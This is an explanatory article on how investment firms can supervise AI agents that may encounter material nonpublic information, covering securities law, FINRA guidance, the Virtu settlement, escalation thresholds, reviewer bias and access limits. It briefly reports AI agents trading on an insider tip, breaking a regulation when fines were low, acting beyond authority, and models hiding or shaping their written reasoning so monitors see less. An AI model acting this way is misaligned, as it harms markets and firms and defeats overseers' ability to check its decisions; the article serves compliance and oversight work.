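Two federal statutes require firms to take steps to prevent misuse of MNPI. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act covers broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act covers advisers, including most hedge fund managers. Under OpenJurist's *15 USC 80b4a*, an adviser must "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies reasonably designed to prevent misuse, taking into account the nature of its business. An adviser breaks the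 law if it writes a good policy and then ignores it, and probably also if its policy no longer fits its business. *Risk #3* (2026), a note by the law firm Proskauer on AI in investment decisions, warns that an adviser may struggle to defend policies that overlook a major way MNPI could reach its trades.

"Reasonably designed" is itself a standard, so the firm has to judge its controls much as the agent judges each fact. Michael and colleagues explain that common industry practice helps define what is reasonable, and that the industry has not yet settled on a practice for AI. They also point out that reasonable does not mean perfect. A firm that tested and enforced sensible controls may have a good defense when one of them fails.

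Broker-dealers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates its member firms under the SEC's oversight. Its main rule on supervision, *3110. Supervision*, leaves final responsibility with the firm. A registered principal, a supervisor who has qualified with FINRA, must review the firm's securities transactions and leave written evidence of the review. The firm must have a process for spotting trades that may break insider trading laws, and must promptly investigate any it finds. If the firm does investment banking, it must report those investigations to FINRA every quarter.

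Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise "each associated person", and an AI agent is presumably not a person. But the rule covers the employees who use the agent and the trades in the firm's own accounts. It also requires procedures to stop supervisors from overseeing their own work or anyone who controls their pay. A portfolio manager whose bonus depends on the agent's trades is therefore a poor choice to review its findings.

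FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) was the first of these reports to include a section on generative AI. It lists risks of agents, such as acting beyond the authority the user intended, misusing sensitive data, and reasoning in so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to data, track its decisions and restrict its actions, and where to require human oversight.

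The next edition, from December 2026, is more specific. Its suggested practices include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). A quarter of member firms told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

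These are suggestions, and some firms are exploring what the last one advises against. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, lists trade execution agents in his post *Emerging Trend in GenAI* among the types of agent that members have begun to consider. He adds that FINRA's observations create no new legal requirements. Still, a broker-dealer that lets an agent place orders should be ready to explain why it departed from published advice.

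### A penalty without an insider trade

Virtu Americas, a broker-dealer, executed orders for large institutions and also traded for its own profit. This combination is lawful but risky, because a trader who sees that a pension fund has just bought a large block of shares may guess that the fund will buy more, and buy before it does.

The SEC sued Virtu in 2023. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), it alleged that from January 2018 to April 2019 Virtu lacked reasonable procedures to keep its own traders away from customers' order information. Two databases held the customers' names, the securities, and the prices and volumes of the trades. National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) quotes the SEC's claim that "virtually all employees" could see this information. Virtu, however, had told customers that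 it kept their data behind information barriers, which are controls that keep confidential information in one part of a firm away from those who trade or publish research.

In December 2025, Virtu Americas agreed to a $2.5 million penalty and a court order barring it from violating Section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped its fraud claims, which concerned what Virtu had told customers. The remaining claim did not require proof that any trader had looked up an order and exploited it. Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) concludes that weak controls can lead to enforcement without evidence of misuse.

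A settlement carries little weight as precedent, and at the hearing on Virtu's motion to dismiss, lawyers for both sides agreed that no earlier case on Section 15(g) was on point. Nobody can say with confidence how a court would apply the section to an AI agent. But the SEC could make nearly the same allegation if the shared database were a firm-wide search index and the traders were research agents. The asset manager in the Corran example could face that allegation from the night its software indexed the lending team's files, a week before anyone proposed the short sale.

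Another law firm, Gesmer Updegrove, writes in *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* that it expects the first cases about AI to resemble Virtu's, with a gap between what a firm says about its controls and what its systems allow. A firm can check for such a gap with little effort. If it tells clients that its research agents cannot see deal files, someone in compliance can ask an agent to find a deal file.

### Whose intent counts

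A fraud case is harder to bring than a case about controls because it requires scienter. No court has considered what that would mean for a language model. The SEC could look instead at the people around the model, as Michael and colleagues expect. It might ask who approved the data sources, whether anyone knew the sources included MNPI, who set the permissions and whether a person reviewed the output. A court may sometimes attribute to the firm what employees learned in the course of their jobs, though a firm is not automatically treated as knowing everything each employee knows.

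The leaked Larkfield figure could reach an agent in three ways, with different results. An analyst might put it in the agent's folder so that the agent trades on it, in which case the analyst has the intent and the agent is only the means. If the analyst instead saves it carelessly and two compliance officers ignore the system's warning, prosecutors would have to argue that the firm was reckless. Or the figure could arrive by email in a shared mailbox, and the agent could read it and buy the shares while everyone at the firm is asleep.

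In that last version, no person knew about the leak when the firm bought the shares, so a fraud claim might well fail. Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asks whether the law has any substitute for scienter when nobody is behind a financial crime. He raises the question after an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked a third party without human instruction. The duties in Sections 15(g) and 204A fill part of the gap, since the SEC could still ask why the agent could read the mailbox and place an order with nobody checking, but the penalty would be for the missing control rather than the trade.

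### The SEC and Congress in 2026

By early December 2026, the SEC had adopted no rule specifically for trading agents. In 2023 it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive software, but later withdrew it. The law firm Proskauer expects examiners to ask whether an adviser understood, tested and supervised its tools. In a speech in December 2025, the director of the SEC's investment management division asked whether an AI agent might itself need to register and who is liable when its output is wrong.

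The director has since told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). In October, the SEC (2026) included both broker-dealers' supervision and "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, among its priorities for examining firms in fiscal year 2027.

Congress has passed no law on the subject. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) led a group of House Democrats in a letter to the SEC about brokers that let customers hand trading decisions to AI agents. Robinhood had launched such a service for shares in May. It classifies the agents that customers connect as third-party tools, which it does not control, supervise or audit (Finder, *Is agentic trading safe?*, 2026). In the letter, the Democrats asked the SEC to answer 13 questions by July 31, covering the legal responsibilities of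 brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). Two weeks after the deadline, a blogger could find no public reply (elmerdata.ai, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).

The letter concerns retail customers, who choose their own agents. An investment firm that uses an agent for its own research has a weaker case for saying that someone else should supervise the agent.

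### One remark, from the file to the audit

Suppose a sales manager at a freight company tells an analyst that Larkfield "has been taking a lot of extra trucks this month". The analyst types up notes of the call, and the fund's agent will read them overnight.

The first control, set before the agent starts, is ordinary software that determines which files the agent can open. The search index applies each document's access limits to every passage in it. Michael and colleagues suggest separating data by deal team, strategy, issuer or contractual restriction. They also warn that an employee on one side of an information barrier may learn something by questioning a model that has read files from the other side. The agent in this example can read the fund's retail research but not its deal files, and it has no access to the order system.

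The call notes carry a provenance tag with the source, the date, the analyst's name and any restrictions on use. The analyst does not know whether the freight company promised Larkfield confidentiality, so the restrictions field is marked "unestablished", a label also used in JusticeAgent. Any summary that draws on the notes must carry the same tag. Otherwise the remark would become anonymous trade gossip within a day or two, as news of the Corran plant closures did.

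The agent then records a separate finding on each question in the mosaic procedure. The remark is nonpublic. It is probably immaterial, because extra trucks could mean strong sales, a new warehouse or a late shipment. The agent cannot tell whether the manager broke a confidence. It searches the log for earlier remarks from the same source, in case someone is passing on a larger fact in pieces, and finds none.

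The missing field causes software to send the remark to a reviewer and hold any order in Larkfield shares until the reviewer answers. The software should do this without relying on the agent to hold back. The firm also has to limit who sees the reason for the hold, because traders can infer from a sudden block that something may be happening at Larkfield.

The reviewer works in compliance and earns nothing from the trade. She reads the notes, calls the freight company and learns that its contract with Larkfield forbids it to discuss volumes. The remark in the notes is immaterial but came from a breach of confidence, so she excludes it. The agent starts again in a fresh session without the notes, and someone deletes anything it wrote about the notes in shared memory. The fund can still trade Larkfield, because the remark would not have mattered to a reasonable investor. If it had been material,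 the reviewer would have put Larkfield on the restricted list.

The log records what the agent opened and found, what the reviewer decided, and when each step happened. FINRA also suggests storing prompts and outputs and tracking which version of the model was used. An auditor could not rerun the decision without knowing the version. Because the log contains the excluded remark, it needs its own access limits.

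Some weeks later, an auditor who took no part in the decision checks a sample. The sample has to include facts that the agent cleared, because reviewers never saw those. The auditor also looks for trades the fund made shortly before important news and works back through the log to see what the agent had read.

### When to escalate

That case was easy because a field was missing. More often, the file is complete but the agent is still uncertain, and the firm has to decide how much uncertainty justifies a review.

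Let *p* be the chance that using a fact leads to a violation, *L* the expected loss to the firm from a violation, and *C* the cost of a review. If the firm skips the review, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it pays for one, and the reviewer always gets the answer right, it loses only *C*. A review is therefore worthwhile when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which means:

Escalate if *p* > *C* / *L*

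If a review costs $200 and a violation costs $2 million, the agent should escalate a fact when the chance of a violation is above 200 / 2,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. An agent that is 99.9 percent sure a fact is harmless should still escalate it, because the remaining chance is 1 in 1,000.

The threshold rises if reviews are slow or unreliable. If waiting for an answer costs the fund another $3,000 in expected profit, *C* rises to $3,200 and the threshold to 1 in 625. If reviewers catch only half the violations they see, a review prevents half as much loss, so the original threshold doubles to 1 in 5,000.

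This formula resembles the reasoning of the purchasing agents that broke a regulation when the expected fine was low, but the firm uses it to decide which facts a person will examine, never to decide whether to make a trade it believes unlawful. For the same reason, the firm should not reduce *L* on the grounds that regulators miss many violations. The firm can also keep the dollar figures out of the agent's instructions by having the agent state only a probability, which ordinary software can compare with the threshold.

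That probability is the weak point because it is hard to verify. Facts the agent estimates at 1 in 20,000 should actually involve violations less often than those it estimates at 1 in 2,000. To be 95 percent confident that violations occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cleared facts, the firm would need to check about 30,000 of them and find none. A new agent has no such record, so at first the firm should escalate facts by category, such as every nonpublic figure from a company's own staff.

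### How many alerts the reviewers get

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 nonpublic facts a week, of which 10 are forbidden, and flags 9 of those 10. The number of alerts then depends almost entirely on how many of the 990 permitted facts it also flags. In Harris's benchmark, this false positive rate ranged from 1 percent to over 30 percent, depending on the model.

| | 1% false positive rate | 25% false positive rate |
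|---|---|---|
| Forbidden facts flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless facts flagged | 9.9 | 247.5 |
| Total alerts | about 19 | about 257 |
| Share of alerts that are forbidden | 48% | 3.5% |
| Cost at $200 per review | about $3,800 | about $51,300 |
| Forbidden facts missed | 1 | 1 |

If each review takes half an hour, the first agent creates about nine and a half hours of work a week and the second about 128 hours, enough for three full-time reviewers. The second agent is no safer, because it misses the same number of forbidden facts. In practice it may well be less safe, because a reviewer who finds a real problem in one alert out of 28 will be tempted to approve the next one after a glance.

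The first agent clears about 981 facts, one of which is forbidden. Each cleared fact therefore carries a risk of roughly 1 in 980, about ten times the threshold of 1 in 10,000. If the firm applied the formula literally, people would have to review every fact, including those the agent clears.

But a forbidden fact normally leads to an insider trade only if the firm trades the affected shares while the fact is still secret. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 facts concern companies whose shares the firm is about to trade. Averaged over all the cleared facts, the risk of a violation falls to about 1 in 20,000, which is below the threshold, but for those 50 it stays near 1 in 980. The firm can therefore review the agent's alerts as they arrive and, before trading a company's shares, have a person check every nonpublic fact the agent has read about that company. Each week, the extra 50 reviews cost $10,000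 and prevent an expected loss of about $100,000.

An auditor who samples the cleared facts at random is much less likely to find the mistake. A sample of 100 out of 981 has about a 10 percent chance of including the one forbidden fact. Random audits are better for estimating an agent's error rate over many months than for catching a particular error.

### Whether reviewers can judge what they see

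These calculations assume that the reviewer is right. Compliance staff tend to trust human review. Sagan Weiss, chief compliance officer of the hedge fund J. Goldman & Co., told a conference that "the biggest compliance risk is not having a human review", according to Informa Connect's *The hidden compliance risk In AI* (2026). She is right that unchecked output is risky, but human review does not remove the risk if the reviewer just agrees with the machine.

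Medical research has measured how strong that tendency can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated correctly about 80 percent of the time when the supplied rating was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent.

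Showing the AI's reasons may not help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on several tasks, including questions from the US law school admission test. People were more likely to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, whether or not it was correct. Both studies are several years old, and neither concerned securities law. But current models write far more persuasive explanations, and law professors have preferred an AI's answers to their colleagues'. A compliance officer also has less chance than a radiologist to learn from mistakes, because a biopsy eventually shows whether a tumor was there, while most judgments about materiality never reach a court.

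Suppose the reviewers stop 80 percent of the forbidden facts that the agent flags. Of the 10 forbidden facts in a week, the agent misses 1 and flags 9, and the reviewers release an average of 1.8 of those 9. The reviewers cause more of the failures than the agent does, so improving only the agent would prevent less than half of them.

A firm can reduce this error by having the reviewer read the original text, the provenance tag and the contract, and write down her own answer, before she sees the agent's. The firm can also plant cases with known answers among the real alerts. If reviewers release 4 of 20 planted forbidden facts, the firm has a rough estimate of their error rate and some evidence of whether it rises with the number of alerts.

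Another option is to have a second AI agent check the first. FINRA's members are already exploring agents that monitor trading for signs of insider dealing, according to Ruppert. A second agent doesn't get tired after 250 alerts, but if it runs on the same model, it will probably miss what the first agent misses. The firm would also have to test the second agent, because FINRA's report suggests that a firm relying on generative AI for supervision should consider the model's accuracy and reliability.

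### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer can read it. This reasoning has provided useful evidence, for example about why the purchasing agents disregarded the environmental regulation.

An agent's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable basis for supervising it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that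 pattern continues, supervisors will have somewhat less written reasoning to review with each stronger base model.

A model's written reasons may be especially unreliable when it judges materiality. It can decide that a supplier's remark is immaterial in very few steps, so it may not need to write them out, as it would for a long calculation it could not do any other way. Its written reasons could then justify an answer it had already reached, perhaps under the influence of a profit target. A reviewer who reads that the trade "would help us meet the quarterly goal, so the remark should count as minor" has a strong reason to escalate. A reviewer learns much less from finding nothing suspicious, because the written reasons may omit what influenced the answer.

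The institute says no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, so firms should keep reading it. They can also use checks that do not depend on the model's own account, such as the log of documents it opened and reruns with and without a particular note. Proskauer advises that investment staff should be able to explain what information a tool relies on and recognize when it is not working. Staff can do much of this with logs and reruns, even if the model's reasoning is unreadable.

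### Access limits and the agent's judgment

A firm can keep forbidden facts away from the agent or trust the agent to recognize them. Access limits work equally well on an agent that misjudges the law and one that understands it but would trade anyway. Apollo's GPT-4 agent could not have bought shares on the merger tip if it had never received the tip or had been unable to place orders. Limits also leave evidence that a regulator can check, such as a list of permissions. After Virtu, that evidence may matter as much as the agent's record of lawful trades.

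Blocking an agent's access to some sources can greatly reduce its errors. Suppose the agent sees 10 forbidden facts a week and catches 90 percent of them, so it misses one a week. If 8 of the 10 come from deal files and customer orders, and the firm blocks both, the agent sees only 2 a week. At the same catch rate, it misses one every five weeks. Without the blocks, it would have to catch 98 percent to do as well.

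Access limits work only where someone can classify a source in advance. The other two facts arrive through channels that research depends on, such as expert calls, suppliers' remarks and an employee's email to a friend. Blocking those channels would leave the agent with only public documents, so it could no longer use the mosaic theory. Access limits can fail for licensed data feeds too, as App Annie's subscribers discovered.

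A fund that holds shares for months can easily accept FINRA's advice to keep agents out of trading systems, because having a person place each order takes only a few minutes. Following that advice would be much more expensive for a firm whose profits depend on reacting within seconds. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that human traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. The traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, but it fits the present state of supervision fairly well.

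A firm could sensibly block the agent's access to deal files and customer orders completely, whatever its test scores, and rely on its judgment for research material, with a person checking the nonpublic facts before each trade. The firm could relax the human check as the agent builds up a record on audited cases. It has much less reason to relax the block, because even an agent with excellent judgment has no lawful research use for a customer's unexecuted order. If the firm gives the agent access anyway, the SEC can object before the agent has done anything with the order.
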